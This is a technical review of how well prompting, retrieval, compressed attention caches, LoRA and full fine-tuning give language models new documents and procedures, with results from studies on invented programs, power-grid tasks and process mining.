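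One comparison seems to favour fine-tuning strongly. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which the three older models they tested could not have seen in pretraining. Guessing would score 25% on these questions. They compared retrieval with LoRA training on the raw articles and on questions with answers.

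| Model | No new material | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

The last column is hard to compare with the others because the researchers replaced the model's usual output with a classifier that chose among the options, and trained it on thousands of similar questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, but both worked from the same collection of passages. The classifier could have learned the events or how language models tend to write wrong options. The same training raised scores by 41 to 48 points on QASC, a public science test whose answers the models may partly have known already, so practice with the format may account for much of the gain.

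Each question also came from a passage of only 200 tokens, so one retrieved passage would often have contained both facts needed for the answer. That is easier than finding two facts in separate manuals. Perhaps the most informative result for a plant is that training on the articles themselves added only about 4 to 7 points, while retrieving them added 38 to 43.

Results from smaller models are mixed. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (Yue, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with a single LoRA update trained on 27,613 Wikipedia passages. With Llama 3.2 1B, retrieval gave exact answers to 17.0% of the questions in HotpotQA, a multi-hop test, and LoRA to 7.7%. LoRA led on ComplexWebQuestions, by 21.7% to 16.3%, and on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, by 55.3% to 43.3%. However, retrieval's StrategyQA score is below chance, which suggests a problem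 with the form of the answers. The models had also probably seen much of Wikipedia in pretraining, so the test is weak evidence about private knowledge.

### Whole documents in the prompt, the weights or a cache

*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on documents whose contents were largely new to the model. Its five tasks covered patient records, research papers, stories and articles, company earnings reports and IBM's technical support notes. It also tested two methods that fall between prompting and fine-tuning and store a document as a compressed attention cache.

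When a model reads a document, each attention head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key k and a value v. A later token sends out a query q, and the head returns

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

leaving out a constant scaling factor. The keys determine which tokens matter to the query, and the values contain what the head passes on. Prompt caching stores them in what engineers call a KV cache, which is large. From the study's figures for Qwen3-8B, one token takes up about 0.14 MiB. An average patient record of 11,700 tokens, roughly 40 kilobytes as text, needs about 1.6 GiB.

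In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) introduced cartridges, which are smaller caches produced by training. The developer starts with the keys and values of the document's first tokens. A model then writes questions about the document, and context distillation on these questions adjusts the small cache while leaving the weights fixed. When they trained the cache on the raw text instead, the model could recite the document almost perfectly but was poor at answering other kinds of question about it.

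Compaction reaches a small cache without that training. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, first collect queries that the model produces while it repeats the document or answers questions about it. They keep the keys that matter most to those queries and fit new values, so that each head returns nearly the same output as before. They also give each remaining key $c_j$ a weight $w_j$, chosen so that

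$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot k_j} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\, e^{q \cdot c_j}$$

where T is the original number of keys and t the smaller one. Suppose that 100 keys replace 5,000. For a query that matches every key equally, the unweighted cache would have only 2% of its former pull against the other text in the prompt. A weight of 50 on each key restores it.

Rakotonirina and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B only the document that held the answer, in one form or another. They trained a separate adapter, meaning a small cache or weight update, for each document, and used the same synthetic questions for every trained method. The scores, out of 100, were:

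| Method | Average of five tasks | Patient records | Earnings reports | Support notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 24.9 | 37.5 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Document in the prompt | 73.6 | 87.4 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Compaction, half-size cache | 73.4 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Cartridge, half-size cache | 70.6 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 64.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| Small added networks (MLP adapters) | 62.2 | 74.8 | 44.1 | 72.5 |
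| Full fine-tuning | 59.8 | 69.0 | 41.6 | 76.0 |

LoRA achieved most of the improvement that came from having the document in the prompt, and nearly matched the prompt on the support notes, the closest of the five collections to operational knowledge. The gap was widest on earnings reports, where answers needed exact figures from tables and a correctly written formula. A model trained on a report has to have stored the figures that it could look up if the report were in its prompt. Part of full fine-tuning's shortfall came from badly formed answers, which also lowered its score on research papers.

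The caches' scores differed more as the caches shrank. At one hundredth of the original size, Compaction fell to 46.5 on patient records, while Cartridges still scored 77.3. But *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports that Cartridges fell from 62.7 at half size to 23.0 at one hundredth on earnings reports.

The ranking also changed with the model. On Google's Gemma 3 12B, putting the document in the prompt averaged 68.9, Compaction 65.2, LoRA 50.8 and Cartridges 37.3. Of the alternatives to the prompt, only Compaction at low compression scored close to it on both models.

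### Several documents at once

In practice, nobody tells the system which document holds the answer. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which Qwen3-8B worked with up to ten retrieved passages, or with the adapters trained on the documents they came from. For LoRA, the researchers averaged the updates. With three documents, a weight matrix W becomes

$$W' = W + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_3A_3)$$

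If only the first document is relevant, its update now has a third of its former strength, and two irrelevant updates come with it.

On the support notes, LoRA scored 57.4 with one retrieved document, below 74.3 because retrieval sometimes picked the wrong document. With three, it scored 23.5, barely above the model's 21.1 with no document. On earnings reports, its score fell from 34.5 to 4.9. Three more complex methods of merging five updates scored within about a point of plain averaging, and larger updates did not help either.

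A single LoRA update trained on all the documents avoids merging and is closer to what a plant would probably build. It scored 40.0 on the support notes and 13.0 on earnings reports, which is better than merging three updates but far below the 74.3 and 49.0 that separate updates scored when the correct one was loaded. Most of LoRA's success with single documents therefore depended on the right document already having been identified.

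Cartridges performed much better than compaction as the number of retrieved passages rose from one to ten. Their score rose from 70.8 to 83.2 on patient records and stayed at about 71 on support notes, in line with ordinary retrieval. Compaction's score fell from 72.9 to 56.3 on patient records and from 65.4 to 26.4 on support notes. Zweiger and colleagues had already found that compaction works better when the model reads the whole text before the cache is divided, whereas separately compacted documents have never been in the same prompt.

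How well cartridges work together depends on their training. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that independently trained cartridges could work together, but they tested only pairs of company reports. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, one per patient, accuracy fell to 26.0%, close to guessing among five options. They then trained cartridges with irrelevant ones added in a quarter of the examples, so that the model learned to attend to the right one. With all 20 loaded, accuracy was 77.8%.

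Rakotonirina and colleagues used this training for Cartridges in the multi-document test, but nothing similar for the LoRA updates or for Compaction. The result is good evidence that merging separately trained weight updates fails, but weaker evidence that weights are inherently worse than caches at holding many documents, because only the Cartridges were trained to be combined.

### Side effects and running costs

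The same study tested whether each method damaged other abilities, namely mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. Compaction and LoRA left Qwen3-8B's scores roughly unchanged. Full fine-tuning severely damaged them, and the largest added networks lowered the mathematics score from about 92 to 60. Cartridges lowered scores by 6% on average and by up to 16 points in programming. They were far more harmful on Gemma 3 12B, where the average mathematics score fell from 88.7 to 36.1, with large differences between runs. This damage probably explains why Gemma answered questions about documents poorly when using cartridges.

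Eyuboglu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on a Llama model, whose general knowledge score fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA update grew, but only to 54.3% as the cartridge grew. The two studies used different models and training settings, so neither method can be assumed harmless without testing it on the model in question.

All the alternatives to putting the full document in the prompt reduce the work per query. The full document adds about 1,000 tokens for an earnings report and 11,000 for a patient record. LoRA needs the least computation because the model processes only the question. Caches fall in between, because the model still attends to the stored keys. On Nvidia H200 chips, Rakotonirina and colleagues could load ten cartridges at a twentieth of full size in 30 to 50 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds to process the 120,000 tokens of original text.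 Ordinary prompt caching narrows that difference, but a full-size cache for that much text would need about 17 GiB.

The methods also differ in how quickly a plant can correct a fact. If the pump's limit changes from 6 to 5 bar, an engineer can edit the text in the prompt at once. Rebuilding a compacted cache for 60,000 tokens took Zweiger and colleagues from about 15 seconds to 12 minutes on one chip, depending on the version of the method. Training a cartridge as good as the full prompt took Eyuboglu and colleagues about half an hour on eight chips. A new LoRA update also needs training, with new questions about the changed limit.

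## Carrying out a procedure the model was taught

An operator usually needs a model to give the right action for a reading that nobody wrote down in advance, rather than to recite the pump rule. For a procedure s and a case x, stating the procedure means reproducing the text of s, while executing it means producing s(x), the result that s gives for x. A test of execution has to use cases that are absent from the examples, because a model might have memorised the examples' answers. It also has to combine conditions in new ways. Suppose the examples cover high pressure in normal running and a filter change at low pressure. They include every part of the rule, but testing whether the model lets the exception override the pressure limit requires a filter change at high pressure, such as 7 bar.

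Models can be much better at describing a procedure than at carrying it out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a small study of simulated sellers choosing where to set up, reports that GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies roughly 30% of the time but turned a description into the correct action only once in 135 judgments. Fine-tuning also produces the two abilities at different speeds. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), the task was to learn that an outcome depends on completing earlier steps in order. With the amount of training the researchers chose, accuracy was 82.7% on direct recall and 68.7% in new contexts, and 50% more training added little.

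### The derivatoid experiment

After their tests on invented facts, Lampinen and colleagues tried an invented procedure, which they describe as exploratory work. A "derivatoid" transforms a mathematical expression in a way that resembles taking a derivative, but with different rules. The main ones are:

| Expression | Original | Derivatoid |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $b^x$ | $x^b$ |
| Polynomial term | $c\,x^e$ | $(c+e)\,x^{e+2}$ |
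| Logarithm | $\log_b x$ | $\log_b \log_b x$ |
| Sine, cosine, tangent | sin, cos, tan | meep, morp, moop |
| Sum | $u + v$ | $du - dv$ |
| Product | $u \times v$ | $v \times u + du \times dv$ |

Here du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v. One of the paper's examples is the logarithm of x to base 39, multiplied by 64 to the power x. With $u = \log_{39} x$ and $v = 64^x$, the logarithm rule gives $du = \log_{39}\log_{39} x$ and the exponential rule gives $dv = x^{64}$. The product rule then combines them:

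$$64^x \cdot \log_{39} x + \log_{39}\log_{39} x \cdot x^{64}$$

The model was never given the rules in writing and had to infer them from k solved examples, either in its prompt or as training data. All the reported tests used products of two types of expression that had each appeared in the examples, but never paired with each other.

In-context learning did better when k was small, but its score hardly changed as k grew, whereas fine-tuning improved steadily. In-context learning probably led at small k because a prompted model can compare the new expression directly with the solved ones and copy the form of their answers. Fine-tuning on four examples repeatedly updates the weights on the same four cases, which a model can fit without learning anything general. More examples are harder to fit in that way, and they cover more of the rules. The researchers also helped fine-tuning by using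 further unseen derivatoids to choose its settings and stopping point.

The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

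The correct answer above, typed as code, has nine items if only words and numbers are counted. An answer that leaves 64 to the power x unchanged in the last factor is wrong, but it keeps eight of the nine in order and scores 0.89. An answer that only swaps the two original factors scores 0.71 without applying either of the rules for logarithms and exponentials. In the pump example, "Reduce speed, then open the bypass" would score 0.5 when the correct order is the reverse. The flat curve for in-context learning may therefore mean that the model picked up the form of the answers from the first few examples and learned little about the rules from the rest. This scoring also makes it less surprising that new pairings scored about as well as familiar ones.

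Lampinen and colleagues then augmented the training data by adding a "reflection" to each answer that named the types of expression involved, such as an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function. This improved fine-tuning on eight examples, and to a lesser extent on four, but only when the reflection came before the answer. It probably helped by giving the model an intermediate step to write at test time, rather than by helping it store the rules better. Reflections written by a language model did not help, although the researchers had not refined the prompt for them. For the pump, a comparable training answer would be "No filter change, pressure above 6 bar: open the bypass, then reduce speed."

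### Learning a program from its text

Derivatoids tested learning from examples, but a plant usually has a written rule. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure by training on the procedure's text. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation that determines how gradient descent changes each weight.

The main test used short, randomly generated Python programs with invented names. One of them, Blaankle, doubles a number and returns the absolute value, so Blaankle(−3) is 6. Untrained models scored zero because the names don't indicate what the programs do. The researchers used 100 programs for training and 100 for testing. They ran the experiments on GPT-4o and on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and repeated the core ones on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

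Training used two losses. The declarative loss, $-\log p_\theta(s \mid c)$, trains the model to predict the program's text $s$ from a context $c$ that names the program. The execution loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$, is the usual SFT loss for predicting the program's result $y$ on an input $x$.

For the 100 test programs, the model only ever trained on the declarative loss. It saw the code but never a result. Cook and colleagues tried two orders of training:

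| Order | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and solved cases for the training programs | Code for the test programs |
| Retroactive | Code for all the programs | Solved cases for the training programs |

A plant following the proactive order would first train the model on the rules for its other equipment and solved cases for each. It would then train the model on the text of the pump rule, without solved cases. In the retroactive order, it would first train the model on the text of every rule, including the pump rule, and then on solved cases for the other equipment.

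Either stage of the proactive order alone left accuracy on the test programs low or close to zero, while both together brought Qwen3-14B to 37%. Training on code alone did little for the same reason as in the reversal curse, which is that the loss has no term for the outputs being tested, such as Blaankle's answer at −3. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general limit of training, in which a model learns the task at hand but often fails to store what the same text implies for a different task. The paper contrasts this with rats that explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. In the proactive order, stage 1 gives the model practice in connecting code with results, so training on new code then changes how it acts as well as what it can recite.

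The order of training may matter less than this suggests. Cook and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on all the material mixed together in a single stage. As they repeated the test programs' code more often, with varied introductions, accuracy approached that of the two-stage method. They suspect that the early repetitions are wasted because the model has not yet learned how code relates to results.

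An average of 37% is far too low for operating equipment. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question with some randomness, so the model could be getting the same third or so of the questions right every time, or getting every question right about a third of the time. An engineer could work around the failures in the first case by finding out which rules the model has learned, but not in the second.

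Several conditions affected how well the method worked:

- Models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, although the larger ones could sometimes give the result directly.
- Varying the words that introduced each program was essential.
- More training programs helped, and so did larger models. Llama 8B with 100 programs did about as well on the test programs as Llama 1B with 800.
- In the retroactive order, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers that it generates itself, worked much better than SFT. SFT first memorised the solved cases and only later improved on the test programs.
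- Models showed a limited ability to chain two programs they had learned separately. Without written steps, only GPT-4o managed it at all.

The researchers also had GPT-4o translate the programs into ordinary English. Models learned less from these descriptions than from code, though the difference was smaller for larger models. This matters for a plant, whose manuals are in prose. Cook and colleagues suggest converting prose into something more structured before training. The pump rule might become:

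> If a filter change is under way: call the supervisor and keep the bypass closed.
> Else if pressure > 6 bar: open the bypass, then reduce speed.
> Else: reduce speed, then open the bypass.

This version also puts the exception first, which makes clear that it overrides the pressure limit. No one has tested whether this wording would help a model learn the rule.

The method also worked for procedures that were not code. A second experiment used 200 artificial grammars that differed in features such as word order and the position of adjectives, with half of them reserved for testing. After either training stage alone, the models' sentences obeyed the test grammars about as often as random strings of the right words. After both stages, their sentences obeyed the grammars far more often, without the models writing any intermediate steps. On LeetCode programming problems, which resemble material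 from pretraining, the models already scored well. The proactive order raised their scores further, but the retroactive order did no better than training on the solved cases alone.

### How many examples an instruction replaces

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that an instruction is worth 100 examples, refers to Qwen3-14B on the random programs. Training on a program's code in stage 2 worked at least as well as training on up to 100 solved cases of the same program. However, both versions of the model had already been through stage 1, which used 30 solved cases for each of 100 programs. If each new instruction saves 100 examples, it takes 30 new procedures to make up for those 3,000 cases, so a plant with only one pump rule to teach would do better to write the 100 examples.

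Instructions in a prompt can have a similar value. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, worked it out for a simple statistical task, in which a predictor has to estimate d unknown numbers. A description that locates each number to within a standard deviation τ has a precision of $c = 1/\tau^2$. Used alone, it leaves an expected error of d/c. If the predictor knows almost nothing beforehand, t examples leave an error of d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

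$$t = c + d + 1$$

With five unknown numbers and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that it describes the wrong task, its value falls to 4.7 examples, and making it more precise hardly helps. Without examples, a predictor has no evidence of whether the description applies, so its predictions have to allow for both possibilities. 100 examples usually provide enough evidence, and the same doubtful description is then worth another 83.5 examples.

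The figures apply only to this task, but the same argument applies to a manual that may be out of date. Including a few recent cases next to the rule would give the model some evidence that the rule still holds. Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models on the task, using prompts that stated how precise and reliable the description was. Every model used a highly specific description far less than an ideal predictor would when it answered without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal with reasoning enabled.

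### Skewed examples and the general rule

Real records rarely cover every case evenly. Cook and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance with three ciphers adapted from well-known ones. The simplest kind of cipher shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns A into D. A shift of 13 is especially common online, so examples taken from the web would contain too many of it. The researchers generated solved examples with a similar imbalance and trained GPT-4o on them. The model's accuracy fell for shifts that were underrepresented in the examples.

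Cook and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4o on the ciphers' code instead, after first training it on LeetCode problems. Its accuracy depended much less on the shift, because the code works the same way for every shift. Training on the code and the skewed examples together gave the best results. They attribute this to the code correcting the bias and the examples giving the model practice in carrying out the steps.

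A plant's logs have the same weakness. If one slowdown in a hundred happens during a filter change, a log of 1,000 slowdowns contains about ten such cases. A model that ignored the exception would still match the log 99% of the time, so training would do little to correct it. The cipher result suggests that training on the written rule as well as the log would help. But that result comes from a single experiment with one model, and the ciphers were variants of ones that were probably in GPT-4o's pretraining data. If the plant has more records of slowdowns during filter changes, adding them to the training data would be simpler.

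### Execution with the procedure in the prompt

Cook and colleagues found that models executed programs less reliably after training on the code than with the code in the prompt. This favours putting a single rule in the prompt if it fits. But models can still make mistakes when following a procedure in the prompt, especially a long one. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes n steps correctly with probability $q^n$. At 99% per step, the probability of completing every step correctly is 95% for a 5-step procedure and 67% for a 40-step start-up sequence.

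Panda and colleagues found that models became less accurate as calculations got longer. They also checked the intermediate steps of the ten models that usually showed their work. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step one. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error. As procedures got longer, the share of first errors that came from losing track, for example by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result, rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. Accuracy also fell when a step needed a result from several steps back. Seven of the models gave the right final answer despite a wrong step in 12–20% of cases, so a correct answer does not prove that a model followed the procedure.

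Language models can fail to apply even a very simple rule when the input is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to assume "true", read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones.

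A written rule may also add little when a model already knows it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of poker decisions, stating the decision rule in the prompt did not reliably make any of three models follow it more often. The evidence suggested that Claude Haiku knew the rule but had difficulty applying it. Larger models may benefit more from written procedures. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) gave two models the same procedures for scientific programming problems. The procedures raised the share of main problems solved by 6.3 percentage points for the model with 27 billion weights, but did not raise it for the model with 9 billion. A plant that wants a small model to follow its procedures may therefore need to train it, even when the text would fit in the prompt.

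### Extensions in 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated *Programming by Backprop* on a stronger model, so it is unknown how far the 37% would rise with a current one. Researchers have instead developed other ways of training instructions into a model's weights.

In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) separated learning how instructions work from learning a particular instruction, as the proactive order does. They trained a "compiler" model on 10 million examples of text-processing tasks. The compiler turns a new written specification into a LoRA update for a small model in seconds, with no further training. On unseen specifications, these updates raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 9.8% to 73.8%. The 32-billion-weight Qwen3, working from a prompt, scored 68.7%. This test kept only cases on which GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini agreed, which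 removed many ambiguous ones. On 1,618 specifications from real users, the small model scored 50.7% and the large one 51.9%. The small model's prompt also included a rewritten version of the instruction, so the result doesn't show that the weights alone held the procedure.

A more direct approach is to turn the instruction into examples. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) used GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 to write thousands of solved cases for each specification, then trained a LoRA update on them for the same small model. This took about a minute. On a set of difficult specifications, 83.6% of answers were correct, compared with 22.4% for the faster compiler. This exaggerates the difference, because the set consisted of cases where the faster compiler had never matched the reference answer exactly. In a separate test, using both models to write the examples instead of GPT-5.4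 mini alone raised accuracy from 74.6% to 85.1%, so the quality of the examples mattered. Saving 100 examples is a weaker reason to train on instructions alone when a strong model can write 3,600 in a minute.

The most capable models can sometimes write a procedure directly into a network's weights, without training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this with game-playing programs and small neural networks. The networks scored half to two-thirds as high as the original programs. They were not language models, so the method is still far from inserting a pump rule into one.

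An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps using software tools. It can load a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts for a type of task, into its prompt. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected records of agents using skills successfully, deleted the skill text and trained models on the remaining actions. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the trained models' work on tasks they did without the skill text. The abstract reports improvements of 54.4% for Qwen3-8B and 24.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but the results table gives 42.8% and 7.3% for the same method.

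Traces of the instructions can remain in the training data after the instructions themselves are deleted. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) points out that the recorded actions often mention the skill, as in "according to the task guidance", which trains the model to cite guidance it can't see. *SKILL0* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning and gradually removes the skill text during training.

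*SkillCore* reports that training can make a model look up information it needs less often, a side effect that may matter more to a plant than the paper's scores. Some skills contain private or system-specific information, which a model should look up rather than guess. Before training, Qwen2.5-72B looked up such skills in 65.4% of the test cases that called for one. After training only on records with the skill text deleted, it did so in 7.0%, and usually went ahead without them. The rate returned to 65.8% when the training data also included one record with its skill text intact for every four with the text deleted. A plant that trains general pump procedures into a model should therefore include cases in which the correct first step is to open the manual for the specific pump.

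## Evidence from operational tasks

Invented procedures allow controlled experiments, but engineers also need evidence from real work, such as dispatching power or inspecting aircraft. Only a few studies of such tasks compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned one. The largest benchmarks put the knowledge in the prompt and measure how well models use it. They are good evidence of how often prompted models fail, but they don't test whether fine-tuning would have helped.

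### Changing a power-system model on request

Optimal power flow is the problem of running a grid at the lowest cost within its physical limits. A computer looks for the values x that

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) = 0, \quad h(x) \le 0$$

where x contains the generators' outputs and the voltages, and f is the cost of generation. The equations g make supply and demand balance at every bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect. The inequalities h keep the power on each line below its limit. When conditions change, engineers have to rewrite parts of this problem. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, tested whether language models could do so from an operator's request, at four levels of difficulty:

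| Level | What the request contains | Example | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact numbers | Raise the load at bus 7 by 10% | 36 |
| 2 | A description of the situation | A heatwave makes the lines likely to sag, so their limits must fall | 30 |
| 3 | Exact numbers and a change to the problem's structure | The same rise in load, but the grid must survive the loss of any one component | 29 |
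| 4 | A description and a structural change | Choose which lines to switch off during a heatwave | 26 |

Level 2 comes closest to operational knowledge, because the model has to know what a heatwave does to a power line. Four experts prepared the test cases from published research. The researchers ran each program a model wrote and checked whether it found the same minimum cost as the experts' program. A program would therefore pass if it left out only a constraint that had no effect on the minimum.

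They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, on 12,000 synthetic examples, 3,000 for each level. Experts had supplied the permitted changes and a set of diagrams linking events such as heatwaves to the limits they affect, so the training data contained the knowledge that level 2 tests. The percentages of correct programs were:

| Model and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
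|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no examples or training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, examples in the prompt | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 63.9 | 23.3 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned, examples in the prompt | 75.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, examples in the prompt | 94.4 | 6.7 | 31.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, examples in the prompt | 33.3 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, richer prompt | Not tested | 26.7 | Not tested | 26.9 |
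| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, examples in the prompt | 77.8 | 6.7 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, richer prompt | Not tested | 23.3 | Not tested | 23.1 |

Fine-tuning produced higher accuracy than worked examples on the same model at every level, and combining them worked best. The largest gain was at level 2, where supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy with examples in the prompt from 0% to 33.3%. At level 4, the tuned model solved three of the 26 cases (11.54%). It solved 46 of all 121 cases, about the same as the much stronger Gemini 3.0 Pro, which solved 45 from a prompt.

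Shen and colleagues also tested a richer prompt, which added instructions for changing the problem in MATPOWER, the software the programs used, along with sample code for common variants and guidelines for turning a described situation into numbers. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 succeeded on seven of the level 4 cases, up from none. The prompted models' earlier scores of zero were therefore due more to information missing from the prompt than to a limit of prompting. No one fine-tuned GPT-5.2 or gave Qwen3 the richer prompt, so it remains unknown which method works better for the same model with the same information.

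The amount of training data made a large difference:

| Training examples | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 22.2 | 0 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 11.5 |

The untrained model scored 50% at level 1. If all three versions had worked examples in their prompts, as the 12,000-example version did, training on 4,000 examples lowered that score and training on 8,000 only restored it. A plant with a few thousand training pairs could see a similar loss on its simplest requests. The paper says that gains at level 2 began to taper after 8,000 examples, but its table swaps the level 2 and level 3 scores in the last row. The swap shows in the 33.3% score, which is ten of 30 cases and can't be a whole number out of 29. With the scores in the right order, level 2 improved as much between 8,000 and 12,000 examples as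 between 4,000 and 8,000.

Training may have helped partly by improving the models' ability to write working code. The untrained models recognised which structural change a request called for in 60–72% of cases, but often failed to implement it. Few of GPT-5.2's programs ran, though most of those that did were correct. When given a description of a situation, the models failed earlier, because they could not work out which limits to change.

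### Switching lines during a wildfire alert

In dry, windy weather, some utilities turn off power lines that might start a fire. Opening a few more lines can relieve overloads elsewhere in the grid, but calculating which ones are best is slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to name up to three lines to open on a standard test grid with 186 lines. They trained it on the outputs of an optimisation program that used a simplified model of power flow. The study had 200 scenarios for both training and testing. A second round of training used 440 pairs of plans, with the plans in each pair ranked by how far they pushed voltages from normal.

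Software checks each plan before anyone uses it. The plan must follow a fixed format and open no more than three lines, all of which must still be available. The system can also generate several plans, test them with power-flow calculations and choose the best, or do nothing if none passes. The power-flow tests are necessary because a plan can satisfy every written rule and still be physically unworkable. Before fine-tuning, the full power-flow calculation failed on the model's plan in half of the scenarios. Fine-tuning reduced the failure rate to below 10%.

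The untrained model had no worked examples in its prompt, though, so this is not a comparison with few-shot prompting. The scenario summaries also left out the grid's numerical values, so no model could calculate a good plan from the prompt. A fine-tuned model could still learn from the optimiser's answers which lines were usually worth opening on this grid.

A more useful baseline was a small conventional neural network trained on the same scenarios. It had the lowest failure rate and low typical costs, but it made very expensive decisions more often than the language models. The second round of training gave the language model better typical voltages than the network in scenarios where both models' plans worked. For a narrow numerical decision with a fixed set of actions, a plant should therefore test a conventional model before fine-tuning a language model.

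### Recognising a valid business process

Process mining studies how organisations carry out their work, usually from computer records. One of its tasks is recognising that "register application, approve application, review application" is in the wrong order. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on five such tasks. The models failed with in-context learning but became accurate after fine-tuning. The comparison did not control for the amount of data, since the prompts contained a few examples and the training sets contained a great many.

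Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa (2025), in *LLMs that Understand Processes*, then asked whether training on some of the tasks would help with others. They trained Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and Mistral Large with 123 billion, each time leaving out the type of task they would test. The last column gives the earlier results for a model with 8 billion weights, trained on the tested task itself:

| Task | Llama 70B, before and after | Mistral Large, before and after | Llama 8B, trained on the task |
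|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sequence valid? | 0.56, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Is this pair in a valid order? | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.42, 0.68 | 0.88 |
| What comes next? | 0.53, 0.65 | 0.62, 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Draw the process as a graph | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Draw it as a tree | 0.62, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.76 | 0.83 |

The first three rows use macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and averages the results. Half of the test sequences were valid. A model that always answered "valid" would score 0.67 on the valid sequences and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.33, so Mistral's starting score of 0.35 was hardly better. Llama developed a bias towards answering "valid" in training and gave that answer for 89.1% of the sequences. A model with the same bias would approve "reduce speed, then open the bypass" at 7 bar.

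The small model trained on the task itself did better in every row except next-activity prediction, where Mistral Large scored higher without having trained on that task. Pyrih and colleagues nevertheless describe the task-specific models as scoring consistently higher. Mistral Large's score there may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used separate examples of the tasks left out of training to choose which version of each model to test.

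These tasks draw on common business sense, so the results may not carry over to a plant's private rules.

### An agent that depends on both methods

A plant can also use in-context learning and fine-tuning for different parts of one job. *One Request, Multiple Experts* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for local electricity networks in which a general model plans the work and passes each part to specialised software. The prompts include worked examples of good plans. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on 1,680 examples for one difficult part, editing the computer model of a network.

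They removed these components in turn and tested the agent on 40 requests, three times each. With Qwen-plus as the general model, the results were:

| Version of the agent | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Complete | 95.8% |
| General model in place of the fine-tuned one | 89.2% |
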